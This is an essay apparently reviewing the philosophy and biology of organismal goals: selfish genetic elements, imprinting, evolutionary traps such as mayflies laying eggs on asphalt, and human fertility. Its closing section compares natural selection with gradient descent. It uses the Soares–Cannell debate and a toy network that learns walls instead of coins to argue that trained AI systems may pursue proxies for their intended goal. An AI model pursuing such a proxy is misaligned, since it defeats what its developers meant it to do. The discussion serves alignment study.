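Okasha argues that calling an organism an agent with a goal assumes more than listing the functions of its traits. A biologist can work out what a meerkat's warning call is for without knowing anything about its teeth, because a function belongs to a trait. But a goal belongs to the whole animal, so saying that the meerkat uses its call, teeth and fur to pursue reproductive success assumes that all these traits evolved because they contribute to that one end. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and Grafen's view of organisms as fitness maximisers also depends on it.

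Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. As with Dennett's free-floating reasons, this description need not refer to anything in the bee's mind. But it works only if the bee's other traits evolved for compatible reasons.

### Three cases in which unity fails

Some males of the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y. Since Y-bearing sperm produce sons, these males father only daughters. Selection explains the trait easily, because the variant gets into all of a male's offspring instead of half. But the male makes far fewer working sperm, and where daughters are already plentiful, Fisher's argument implies that he would have more grandchildren if he had sons. Unlike most of the fly's traits, such as its mating behaviour, this one does not promote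 the fly's reproduction.

Okasha's second case is an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps itself there with its jaws. This makes a sheep more likely to swallow the ant, and the fluke must get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. The case is weaker evidence about what selection builds into an organism, because the climbing is an adaptation of the fluke and healthy ants don't do it. But it matters just as much for prediction, because someone who knew only what benefits ants would never expect the climb, and might expect it after learning about the fluke's life cycle.

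For the third case, Okasha imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. While the gene is rare, the killing barely helps it spread unless the surviving pups benefit. Suppose a mother with one copy has ten pups, five of which inherit it, and half the pups in a full litter normally survive. On average, 2.5 pups with the gene survive. If she kills the other five and the extra milk raises the remaining pups' chance of survival to 70 per cent, 3.5 survive. The killing helps the gene spread, but it leaves the mother with 3.5 surviving offspring instead of 5. One can explain her behaviour by selection, but not as something she does to leave more young.

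Flour beetles carry real genes, called *Medea*, that work in a similar way. A mother with *Medea* poisons all her eggs, and only the offspring that inherit it make the antidote. *The impact of local population genetic background on the spread* describes experiments in which another genetic element that interferes with *Medea* sometimes eliminated it from beetle populations.

### How a harmful gene can spread

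The mouse gene and the fly's X chromosome are selfish genetic elements, which Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, define as stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or suffers. An element that gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm is called a "driver".

A short calculation shows how much harm a driver can do and still spread. Suppose that carriers pass it on to a share *k* of their offspring and that their fitness is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the fraction they lose. In a population of constant size, each individual has two offspring on average, since every offspring has two parents. While the driver is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy and mates with a non-carrier. A carrier therefore has 2(1 − *s*) offspring, of which 2*k*(1 − *s*) are carriers. The driver spreads if

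2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1

Under ordinary inheritance, *k* is one half, so the left side is 1 − *s* and any harm makes the gene decline. With *k* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, the left side is 1.26. The number of carriers grows by 26 per cent per generation even though the gene reduces each carrier's fitness by 30 per cent. At that rate, carriers would increase from one in 10,000 to about one in 100 within 20 generations. A driver that reached every offspring could spread even if it reduced its carriers' fitness by almost half.

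Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, derive an equivalent condition and show that if one copy does as much harm as two, a driver that can spread while rare goes on to replace the alternative completely. Every individual then has two copies, so the driver no longer gains from biased inheritance, but the population is 30 per cent less fit than before the driver spread.

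The example depends on the driver working in both sexes. Many known drivers kill sperm and so work only in males. If females suffer the same loss of fitness but pass the gene to half their offspring, the average number of carriers that each carrier leaves is (1 − *s*)(1 + 2*k*)/2. With the same values of *k* and *s*, this is 0.98, so the gene dies out.

### Genes that depend on which parent they came from

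Conflict can also arise between the two copies of a single gene. For most genes, the copies from the mother and father are about equally active. For a few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants, a copy's activity depends on which parent it came from, and often one copy is silent. Biologists call this genomic imprinting. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, review the leading explanation, which the biologist David Haig proposed.

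Haig's explanation depends on the fact that a mother's later offspring may have a different father from the foetus she is carrying. Suppose that the foetus can take extra food that raises its own chance of survival by 10 percentage points but reduces the number of the mother's later offspring by an average of 0.3, and that another male fathers all her later young. Each later offspring has a 50% chance of inheriting the foetus's maternal copy of a gene. On average, the extra food therefore adds 0.1 surviving carriers of that copy and removes 0.15. It also adds 0.1 surviving carriers of the paternal copy but removes none, because the later offspring don't inherit that copy. Selection therefore favours maternal copies that make the foetus take less food and paternal copies that make it take more.

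In mice, the gene *Igf2* makes a protein that promotes growth before birth, and mainly the father's copy is active. Another gene, *Igf2r*, helps to remove that protein, and mainly the mother's copy is active. Pups are born about 40 per cent lighter than normal if the paternal copy of *Igf2* does not work, and too heavy if the maternal copy of *Igf2r* does not work. A normal pup's weight results partly from these two opposing effects, which are not visible in its appearance and which researchers discovered by disabling one of the genes.

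Biologists often say that the two copies have different "interests". Brian Charlesworth, a population geneticist, objected to such language in a review of a book on genetic conflict, because genes do not want anything. Ågren and Patten think the language is useful for finding hypotheses, provided somebody then checks them with explicit models of inheritance. Biologists have confirmed with such models that imprinting can evolve when one copy is more likely than the other to be present in relatives. Ågren and Patten report that the evidence mostly fits Haig's theory.

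The biologist Robert Trivers extended the idea from growth to the mind. Okasha quotes his claim that people literally have "a paternal self and a maternal self", which are often in conflict, and notes that Haig has argued similarly. Okasha calls the hypothesis interesting but speculative and takes no position on it. It needs evidence beyond the mouse genes, because opposing genes can produce a single intermediate birth weight, and they might likewise produce a single intermediate level of, say, attachment to the mother. To support Trivers, researchers would have to find that imprinted genes maintain competing motives in the same person, not just that they affect the brain.

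### What keeps the parts working together

Okasha's main claim is that such failures are partial, because organisms have evolved mechanisms that suppress internal conflict. The most general mechanism is fair meiosis. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of the two copies of a gene an equal chance of ending up in any given egg or sperm. When *k* is fixed at one half, a gene can spread by selection only if it helps its carriers to reproduce or helps relatives who share it.

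Mitochondria have their own DNA and multiply inside cells, so two lineages in one cell could compete, and the one that copied itself faster might win even if it supplied less energy. In most animals this competition hardly arises, because offspring inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. The biologists Laurence Hurst and W. D. Hamilton proposed that separate sexes evolved because they limit this competition. As Ågren and Patten recount, Hurst and Hamilton compared organisms whose cells fuse during sex with organisms that exchange only nuclei and keep their own mitochondria. They found separate sexes only in the first group.

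Inheritance from one parent also creates a conflict. Because males do not pass on their mitochondria, harm to male reproduction does not affect selection on mitochondrial genes. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the flowers from making pollen, which can leave more resources for seeds. Nuclear genes pass through pollen as well as seeds, and in many of these species selection has favoured nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

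The same problem arises among the cells of a many-celled body, since a cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants there. Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, so their cells start out genetically almost identical, and a mutation that makes damaged cells kill themselves can spread by protecting the animal that carries it. This programmed cell death removes many cells that might otherwise become cancerous. When it fails, selection among cells can produce a tumour that grows until it kills the animal.

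Publishers Weekly's *The Paradox of the Organism* (2025), a review of a collection of essays on these conflicts, mentions a contributor who regards selfish parts such as cancers as separate from the organism and its interests. On that definition a tumour is no exception to unity of purpose, but only because the definition excludes whatever breaks that unity. A doctor trying to predict what the patient's body will do next still has to predict what the tumour will do.

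### The parliament of genes

General safeguards do not stop every driver, so Scott and West ask what happens when one evades them. They build on the biologist Egbert Leigh's comparison of the genome to a parliament. A gene that biases its own inheritance usually lowers the success of most other genes in the body. Those genes far outnumber the few that would benefit, so a mutation that suppresses the driver is more likely to occur among them than a new driver is to occur among the few.

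The model concerns "trait distorters", which increase their own transmission by shifting a trait away from the value that would be best for the individual. A mutation elsewhere in the genome can suppress the distorter, though suppression itself lowers the individual's fitness somewhat. The suppressor spreads whenever this reduction is smaller than the one it prevents. If the distorter lowers fitness by 5 per cent and suppression lowers it by 1 per cent, for example, individuals with the suppressor do about 4 per cent better than those without it. Suppression may often lower fitness very little. In one fly species, a suppressor destroys the RNA copies of a gene that distorts the sex ratio, and Scott and West expect this to have a negligible effect on fitness.

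Weak distorters can therefore persist, but they do little damage, while strong ones are suppressed and disappear faster. Selection on the distorters themselves tends to make them stronger, as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. They then become strong enough for suppressors to spread.

Scott and West also estimate how distorted a trait should be on average over a long period in which new distorters and suppressors keep arising. If a fraction *θ* of the genes would benefit from a distortion, and distorters and suppressors arise at rates *d* and *r* per gene, the average distortion is roughly

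*θd* / [(1 − *θ*)*r*]

of what it would be without suppression. In human females, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus, which would all benefit from a bias towards daughters, make up about 4 per cent of the genes. If *d* and *r* are equal, the average distortion is about 4 per cent of its full strength. The result is sensitive to that assumption, however. If suppressors are ten times harder to produce than distorters, it rises to about 42 per cent.

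The model leaves out drivers that can spread without altering a trait, such as those that kill rival sperm, and transposons, which are sequences that copy themselves to new places in the genome. Scott and West exclude these because they do not favour a different value of any trait, and because reducing their costs would benefit every gene, including the driver. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, make a similar distinction between elements that distort transmission and elements that distort traits. Both kinds are relevant to Okasha's question, though, because a male that loses half his sperm to one of his own chromosomes has a part that does not serve his reproduction.

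Suppressors do not always benefit the organism as a whole either. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a yeast gene that protects spores from a driver's poison, but only the spores that inherit the gene. The spores without it still die, so the suppressor gains a transmission advantage from the driver it counters.

### How often unity fails

The best evidence comes from fruit flies, in which suppression of drivers ranges from rapid to absent. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes a driver on the X chromosome of *Drosophila simulans* that spread out of south-east Africa over about two decades. It quickly became common wherever it arrived and left populations with far more females than males. Suppressors followed within years and restored the normal sex ratio.

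By contrast, researchers have looked repeatedly since the 1940s for suppressors of the driver in *D. pseudoobscura*, Okasha's example, and found none. This driver is probably more than a million years old, and it reaches a frequency of about 30 per cent near the border between the United States and Mexico. One subspecies has completely suppressed a younger driver, so the species can evolve suppression. Price and colleagues suggest that the old driver may have become too complex to suppress easily, since it lies in a block of more than 2,100 genes that the fly inherits together. They do not yet know which of those genes matter. In a case like this, *r* in Scott and West's formula might be very small.

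*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025, preprint) examined a sperm-killing driver in *D. melanogaster*. The researchers crossed flies carrying the driver with 90 inbred strains from North Carolina and counted how many offspring inherited it. Over half the strains carried suppressors. Males with the driver and one strong suppressor produced 225 offspring on average, compared with 104 for males with the driver but without that suppressor.

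Those numbers also help to explain why the driver is rare. A male without the suppressor typically passed the driver to nearly all of his offspring, which made about 104 copies. A male with the suppressor passed it to only about 55 per cent, but he had more offspring, so he passed on about 124 copies. Killing sperm therefore did not increase the number of copies of the driver in this experiment. It may do so in the wild, where a male has fewer chances to use all his sperm.

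| Driver | Frequency in the wild | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| X chromosome, *D. simulans* | High soon after arrival | Spread within years |
| *Segregation Distorter*, *D. melanogaster* | Under 10% | In over half of 90 strains |
| X chromosome, *D. subobscura* | About 20% since the 1960s | Has not spread |
| X chromosome, *D. pseudoobscura* | Up to about 30% | None found |

The figures for *D. subobscura* come from *The suppression of a selfish genetic element increases a male's mating success*. Four drivers in well-studied flies are not enough to estimate a rate for organisms in general. Patten and colleagues argue that biologists still need quantitative measures of internal conflict. Surveys can also miss drivers that suppressors have silenced. Scott and West note that crosses between fly species sometimes produce very uneven sex ratios because the hybrids inherit a driver without its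 suppressor.

The size of a failure is easier to estimate. If 30 per cent of fathers had only daughters and the rest had equal numbers of sons and daughters, 35 per cent of the next generation would be male, instead of the 50 per cent Fisher's argument predicts. That is a large error, but it is an upper estimate for *D. pseudoobscura*, because it uses the driver's highest frequency and assumes that males with the driver are as fertile as others. The driver affects the rest of the fly much less, and the fly's wings and eyes still work as usual.

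The most widespread elements usually have less dramatic effects. DNA descended from transposons makes up nearly half of the human genome, though very few of the copies can still move. *Fruit of Preterition* points out that internal conflict can persist when the harm to the organism is too slight for selection to act on. A biologist observing an animal's behaviour would not notice so small a loss of fitness.

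Even *Nasonia*, the wasp whose sex ratios closely matched Hamilton's predictions, sometimes carries a driver. A few wild males have an extra chromosome called PSR, which destroys the other chromosomes from the father soon after fertilisation. The egg, which would have become a daughter, instead develops into a son that carries PSR. Hamilton's formula still describes how many eggs a mother should fertilise, but to predict how many sons she will have, a researcher also needs to know whether her mate carried PSR.

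## Do organisms pursue what they were selected for?

Even when all of an organism's traits evolved because they helped its ancestors reproduce, the organism may pursue something other than reproduction. The plankton that adjust their depth to a lamp are a simple example. Some evolutionary psychologists, who study minds as products of selection, think the same is true of every animal, including humans.

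### Executing adaptations

The usual wording of this view comes from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers" in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). An adaptation is a trait that selection kept because of what it did for the organism's ancestors. An organism executes an adaptation by responding as the trait makes it respond, whether or not this now helps it reproduce. Their reason, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection cannot fit an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. Selection can only favour responses that did well across many past situations.

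Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that animals behave adaptively today only because selection shaped their mechanisms in the past and because present conditions resemble past ones in the ways those mechanisms depend on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about the risks of AI, took up the phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). His main example is taste. Sugar and fat were scarce and valuable to our ancestors, and people still crave them where they are cheap and harmful. If taste buds tracked fitness, someone who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

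The original essay also compares organisms to a toaster. Its designer meant it to make toast, but the toaster does not contain the designer's intelligence, so it will not reshape itself to fit a whole loaf. The later book version keeps only a companion example, a cross-head screwdriver that doesn't change shape to fit a slotted screw. The designer's idea of turning screws helped bring the screwdriver into existence, but that idea was in the designer's head. The screwdriver has only its shape, and a murderer can use it as a weapon or a child can use it as a chisel.

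Design leaves the designer's purpose outside the product, just as selection leaves its criterion outside the organism. Unlike selection, though, a toaster's designer can foresee that someone might put a loaf in it, and can add a guard. A misused toaster also does very little, whereas an animal has senses and limbs and can pursue the wrong thing with skill.

Some critics think the term "adaptation-executer" confuses two levels of explanation. A chess program finds winning moves by executing instructions, and an animal might likewise maximise its expected fitness by executing adaptations. The comparison suggests testing how animals behave in surroundings that are new to them. A good chess program will search for a win in a position nobody has played before. If animals maximise fitness in the same sense, they should look for ways to reproduce in the new surroundings and change behaviour that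 stops working.

### How a proxy stops working

Female mayflies have to lay their eggs in water. Light reflected from a smooth water surface is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Ancestral females that flew towards such light laid in water more often than females that did not, so the response spread. Almost everything outdoors that reflected light in this way was water, so a female that could tell water from a perfect imitation would have had no advantage.

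Smooth, dark asphalt polarises light much as water does, so polarised light became a less reliable sign of water once people built roads. Mayflies near roads still fly towards it because their nervous systems respond to the light, not to whether their eggs survive. The loss of her eggs cannot correct a female's own response, but it can change the next generation by leaving fewer mayflies that respond as she did. This helps only if some females inherit a better response.

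### Giant eggs and beer bottles

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that an artificial object can attract an animal more strongly than the natural one. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), he describes offering oystercatchers a choice of three eggs: one of normal size, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as large as the gull's. The birds mostly chose the largest, although they could hardly sit on it. A preference for larger eggs may have served oystercatchers well enough when the largest egg in the nest was only slightly bigger than the rest. No oystercatcher had met a giant egg, so selection had not set an upper limit on the preference.

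A beer bottle can have the same effect on a beetle. In September 1981, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded bottles. The males fly in search of females, which are large, flightless and golden brown, with dimpled backs. The bottles were also golden brown and had small bumps near the base. In *Beetles on bottle* (2011), Rentz calls the bottles "super females".

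To test the attraction, Gwynne and Rentz placed four bottles on open ground (*Beetles on the Bottle*, 1983). Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. They saw six males mount bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. Ants attacked one male at the side of a bottle, and Rentz told Live Science that pieces of many beetles lay around some of the more attractive bottles (*Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*).

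The experiment was tiny and did not vary the bottle's features one at a time. Australian Geographic adds that the beetles ignored bottles of other shades and bottles that still held beer, so colour probably mattered and beer probably did not. The importance of the bumps is uncertain. The harm to the species is also uncertain. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that brewers removed the bumps after learning that the bottles affected the beetle population, but it gives no source. Scientific American's *IgNobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* notes that nobody had studied that effect.

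### Mayflies on dry roads

The evidence from mayflies is much stronger, because researchers have isolated the cue. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, worked beside a mountain creek near Budapest. Six species of mayfly were mating over a dry road and laying eggs on it, although the creek was only one to five metres away. The researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road, changed their positions at random, and counted how many insects landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. These are the totals of their counts on three evenings:

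| Surface | *Rhithrogena*, May 1996 (14 counts) | *Rhithrogena*, June 1996 (10 counts) | *Epeorus*, May 1997 (5 counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 530 | 217 | 241 |
| Shiny white plastic | 10 | – | – |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 4 | – | – |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | – | 38 | – |
| Matt black cloth | – | – | 1 |
| Matt white cloth | – | 3 | 0 |

The black plastic attracted the mayflies because, unlike the other sheets, it reflected strongly, horizontally polarised light. The slightly shiny cloth, which polarised light more weakly, attracted a few insects. Neither shininess nor darkness alone was enough, since the mayflies ignored the foil, the white plastic and the matt black cloth. Heat doesn't explain the attraction either, because the black plastic was no warmer than the other sheets. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*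 reports that practically no mayflies landed on a surface that copied the texture of rose petals and polarised little light.

A typical female on the road flew across a smooth, dark patch, turned back at its edge, faced into the breeze, touched the surface several times and then landed to lay. She could carry 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die if laid on asphalt. Her actions have much of the plasticity and persistence that Nagel looked for in goal-directed behaviour, but they lead her to a surface that polarises light, whether or not it is water. She carries out the whole sequence competently on asphalt, although the comparison between organisms and machines suggests she would falter outside the conditions for which selection fitted her.

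Several responses can fail together. Females of the mayfly *Ephoron virgo* fly upstream before they lay, which makes up for the downstream drift of their eggs and larvae. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) reports what happened when they reached a bridge over the Danube. The bridge interrupted the river's polarised reflection, its lamps drew the insects upwards, and the asphalt polarised the lamplight. Females laid their eggs on the road and died there in a layer several centimetres thick. About 99 per cent of the corpses were female.

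To separate the two kinds of attraction, the researchers set up polarised and unpolarised lights of the same intensity above the river. They identified about 150,000 mayflies in 1,500 photographs, and the polarised light had attracted five to ten times as many as the unpolarised light. Young males normally shed their last skin on the riverbank, but here they did so on the bridge's pale concrete pavement, which polarises hardly any light. A biologist who knew how mayflies find water could have predicted much of this from a plan of the bridge, but one who knew only that they lay their eggs in water would not have predicted any of it.

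### How common are such traps?

Biologists call these cases evolutionary traps, or ecological traps when the animal's mistake is to choose a poor habitat. Other examples in the review *Evolution of the polycrisis* include island animals that respond naively to introduced predators, and seabirds that cannot tell the cues of floating plastic from those of plankton. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, insects that lay eggs on surfaces that polarise light are perhaps the most compelling case.

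Many animals still cope with new conditions. *Rapid environmental change in games* contrasts species that fall into traps with species whose first responses to rapid change are adaptive. We can't tell from the published cases how often each happens, because researchers are less likely to study a bird that does well in a new suburb than a beetle that tries to mate with a bottle.

An animal can sometimes escape a trap by learning. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give an animal only one chance to respond. An adult *Ephoron virgo* dies by the morning after it emerges, so it cannot learn from the fate of its eggs. Even an animal that lives long enough to learn needs some signal of success, such as a full stomach or a sweet taste, and that signal is itself a proxy.

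Selection does not always correct a harmful preference quickly. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) bred spider mites for ten generations according to which host plant they chose. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato throughout, and by the end this preference had become maladaptive.

### Do people pursue reproduction?

Contraception is the usual evidence that human goals differ from what humans were selected for. Among our ancestors, sexual desire led to children often enough for selection to favour it. Couples who use contraception can satisfy that desire without having children. World fertility has fallen from about five births per woman in the 1960s to a little over two, and in South Korea it was about 0.7 in 2023.

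Low fertility alone does not show that people fail to maximise their fitness, because parents with fewer children can give each of them more and so might have more descendants in the long run. Lack argued similarly that birds do best with a limited clutch. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in humans with records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of all their descendants. People who had small families had better educated and richer descendants, but fewer of them. At least in modern Sweden, small families do not seem to be a way to maximise fitness.

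Many people use contraception to decide when to have the children they want. Surveys in Europe have long found that people want about two on average, more than they have in most of those countries. Selection evidently gave humans more than a desire for sex. Most parents love their children, and many people without children want them. These motives are much closer to reproductive success than a taste for sugar is, though they still differ from it. Adoptive parents, for example, can love a child who shares none of their recent ancestry.

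Selection on fertility also continues. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues reported in 2011 that women's average age at first birth on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, had fallen from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, partly because of genetic change. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with longer schooling had fewer children, and that these variants had become slightly rarer during the twentieth century. If people who strongly want children have more of them, and their children inherit some of that wish, the wish should become more common.

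Evidence of continuing selection on fertility partly supports the claim that people's goals diverge from what they were selected for, though it is sometimes cited against that claim. Grafen's proof implies that selection would have nothing to act on if everyone already used the best strategy for reproduction, so continuing selection suggests that not everyone does. Selection may reduce the divergence over many generations, but contraception, housing and customs can change within one.

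### Failure or success?

Nate Soares and Jacob Cannell disagreed about the human case while arguing over what it implies for AI. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares imagines an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that finds safe places with plenty of food more efficiently. The offer would also make the person more attractive to potential partners, enough to make up for any lost charm. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children no longer had genomes.

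Thought experiments are imperfect evidence, because people who said they wanted descendants above all else might lose friends and partners, but a reader can still consider the offer in private. Soares grants that people care a great deal about children, and that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase an average person's fitness. He claims only that people regularly trade fitness for other things. One reader of the essay replied that even the biologists who modelled animals as fitness maximisers mostly treated this as a simplification. *Some humans are fitness maximizers* disputed the essay, but its author later withdrew it.

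Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks critics focus on a detail and ignore the result. By his measure, the number of copies of a species' genes, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. The human population passed eight billion in 2022. To Cannell, a real failure would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and archaeologists have found no sign of one. He adds that some people consciously want many descendants, and that their genes would spread if other motives for having children weakened too much.

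The pseudonymous critic TekhneMakre objects that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives. Such a gene can spread even if it lowers reproduction in the whole species, as wood did among the fruit bushes. Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger groups and can suppress genes that do too much damage. TekhneMakre answers that selection on these groups is far weaker than selection among genes within a population.

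The critics compare people with what they could do if they wanted only to spread their genes. Another participant notes that men who wanted only that would pay their life savings to be sperm donors, and hardly anyone does. Cannell compares humans with other apes, or with a species that has died out. Both comparisons can be correct, because people can have many surviving children without aiming to maximise their number. Hunger, curiosity and love of children helped people survive and raise families, and farming and medicine kept more of their children alive.

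The size of the human population is therefore poor evidence about what people want. Another reader observes that cattle are even more successful than humans by total body mass because people breed them, but this doesn't show that a cow wants descendants more than a person does. The absence of ruined cities from earlier intelligent species is also weak evidence, since such intelligence may be rare.

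Humans pursue goals that differ from reproductive fitness, but this has not so far stopped the species from growing. If fitness is not a target at all, as Sotala argues, "failure" is a misleading word for this divergence. The difference between people's goals and what they were selected for still matters when predicting how they will respond to a new contraceptive.

### Are proxies defects?

No animal can use fitness itself to guide its behavior, because it has to act before its descendants exist. The conditions that will affect those descendants may not exist yet either. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains that migratory birds often have little time to choose a breeding site and have to judge it by cues such as vegetation. Those cues must indicate how good the site will be later in the season, when there are chicks to feed.

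Better information is sometimes available, but it takes time or energy to get. As an invented example, suppose a mayfly could make an extra test for water but would lose 1 per cent of her eggs by doing so. If a share *q* of the polarising surfaces she meets are dry, a female that relies on the light alone saves 1 − *q* of her eggs, while one that always makes the test saves 0.99. The test saves more eggs only if *q* is greater than 0.01. Before there were roads, dry polarising surfaces were rare outside places such as natural asphalt seeps, so selection would have removed the test.

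If a fifth of the surfaces are now dry, the careful female saves 99 per cent of her eggs and the trusting one saves 80 per cent, so the careful female saves about 24 per cent more. Even with that advantage, if daughters simply copied their mothers, careful females would need about 43 generations to increase from one in 10,000 to half the population. That is 43 years for a species that breeds once a year, and it would take longer if no mayfly yet had a mutation for the test.

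A similar calculation applies to the male jewel beetle. Gwynne told Live Science that an occasional mating error does a male little harm because sperm takes little effort to produce. If mounting the wrong object reduces a male's reproductive success by a hundredth of what a mating adds, he should try anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a female. An eager male would then be well adapted to a landscape without bottles, but not to one where he may stay on the glass until ants kill him. Gwynne also said that he had never heard of a female making a mating error, but female mayflies can make disastrous errors at a later stage of reproduction.

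Cues that took little effort to use were thus often the best choice in the conditions where selection took place, and their failure in new conditions does not show that selection worked poorly. But some cues were probably never the best choice. The fig wasps that Greeff and Newman studied did not produce the best sex ratio even in figs, where their ancestors had bred, so their error is better evidence of a defect than the mayflies' behavior on asphalt.

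## Are trained neural networks designed or selected?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions or more in the largest networks. Engineers decide how the network combines its weights with its input, what data to train it on and how to score its output. A training procedure then sets the weights. Nobody chooses a particular weight after predicting what it will do, so a trained network does not fully count as a designed system. But its weights do not reproduce as organisms do, so it does not clearly count as a selected system either. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the behaviour of organisms, such as mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt, helps predict what trained networks will do.

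### How gradient descent works

Most training uses gradient descent. The program runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates the *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the outputs are. For each weight, it then works out the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and all the others stayed the same. Finally, it moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

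new weight = old weight − *η* × slope

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with new examples, often many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions and receives rewards, and the program adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Developers usually train a language model to predict the next word of human text, then apply reinforcement learning.

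A network with two weights can show how a proxy can get into a trained system. Suppose the network predicts the reward at a spot in a video game. A coin there gives it a signal of strength 1, and a wall gives it one of strength 3, because walls are bigger. The prediction is *a* times the coin signal plus *b* times the wall signal. In training, every coin is beside a wall and is worth a reward of 1, so any weights for which *a* + 3*b* = 1 give perfect predictions.

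If both weights start at zero, *b* grows three times as fast as *a* because its slope is always three times as large. Training stops at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. The network then predicts a reward of 0.1 for a coin without a wall and 0.9 for a wall without a coin. If one coin in fifty had been away from a wall, only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would have fitted every example. Gradient descent would eventually have reached those weights, but the correction would have been more than 500 times slower than the initial learning.

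### How it differs from natural selection

Natural selection also moves a population toward higher fitness in small steps. If fitness increases linearly with a trait, the covariance in the Price equation equals the slope of fitness against the trait times the trait's variance. Selection alone then shifts the trait's average in proportion to the slope, just as gradient descent shifts a weight. The variance acts like the learning rate, so without variation, selection doesn't change the average.

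Mutations supply that variation without regard to whether they help. Gradient descent doesn't need a supply of variants, because the program works backwards from the error at the output and calculates the slopes for all the weights at once. This is a large advantage when there are many weights, because a random change to a million weights would typically have only about a thousandth of its length along the most helpful direction. But the calculation involves no foresight, because the slopes describe only how small changes to the present weights would affect the error on examples the network has already received.

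Gradient descent also assigns credit more precisely than natural selection does. A useless gene can spread beside a useful one, but gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight, much like Lehtonen and Otsuka's causal derivative. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its slope is zero. However, knowing what each weight contributes doesn't reveal which feature of the world matters. In the coin example, most of the credit went to the wall even though the program calculated both slopes correctly.

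Training normally adjusts one network rather than a population. The network's weights cannot make extra copies of themselves, so nothing in it corresponds to the X chromosome that destroys a male fly's Y-bearing sperm. A network may still contain parts that push its output in opposite directions, but those parts don't arise by reproducing more than others.

Writers who compare gradient descent to natural selection disagree most about inheritance. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the last step left, whereas an animal's offspring start without most of what their parents learned. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* therefore suggests that natural selection corresponds to choosing a network's architecture, starting weights and learning rule, and that gradient descent corresponds to learning within a brain. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman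 instead compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to how a trained model learns from the text it is given.

Natural selection also has no developer. Developers test a network during training, and if they dislike the results, they can change the data or the reward and train it again, as Sims did when his virtual creatures fell over instead of walking. They use foresight to choose the selection criterion and conditions, but not the weights.

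This last difference matters most for goals. Calculated slopes make training fast, but when two goals produce the same score, the loss doesn't favor the intended one. A developer who suspects that a network relies on walls can add coins in open ground, but nobody did the equivalent for mayflies. So a trained network is best described as a selected system in the loose sense that its features are present because changes like them improved a score that people chose.

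### Are the parts of a trained network separable?

Experiments on evolved circuits suggest that selection tends to produce tangled systems when the task stays fixed and connections are not penalized. Gradient descent usually works under similar conditions, since an ordinary loss depends only on a network's output.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and the software mutated the networks that drew them. Over many generations, visitors found pictures such as a skull and a butterfly. The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks with the same layout to draw these pictures.

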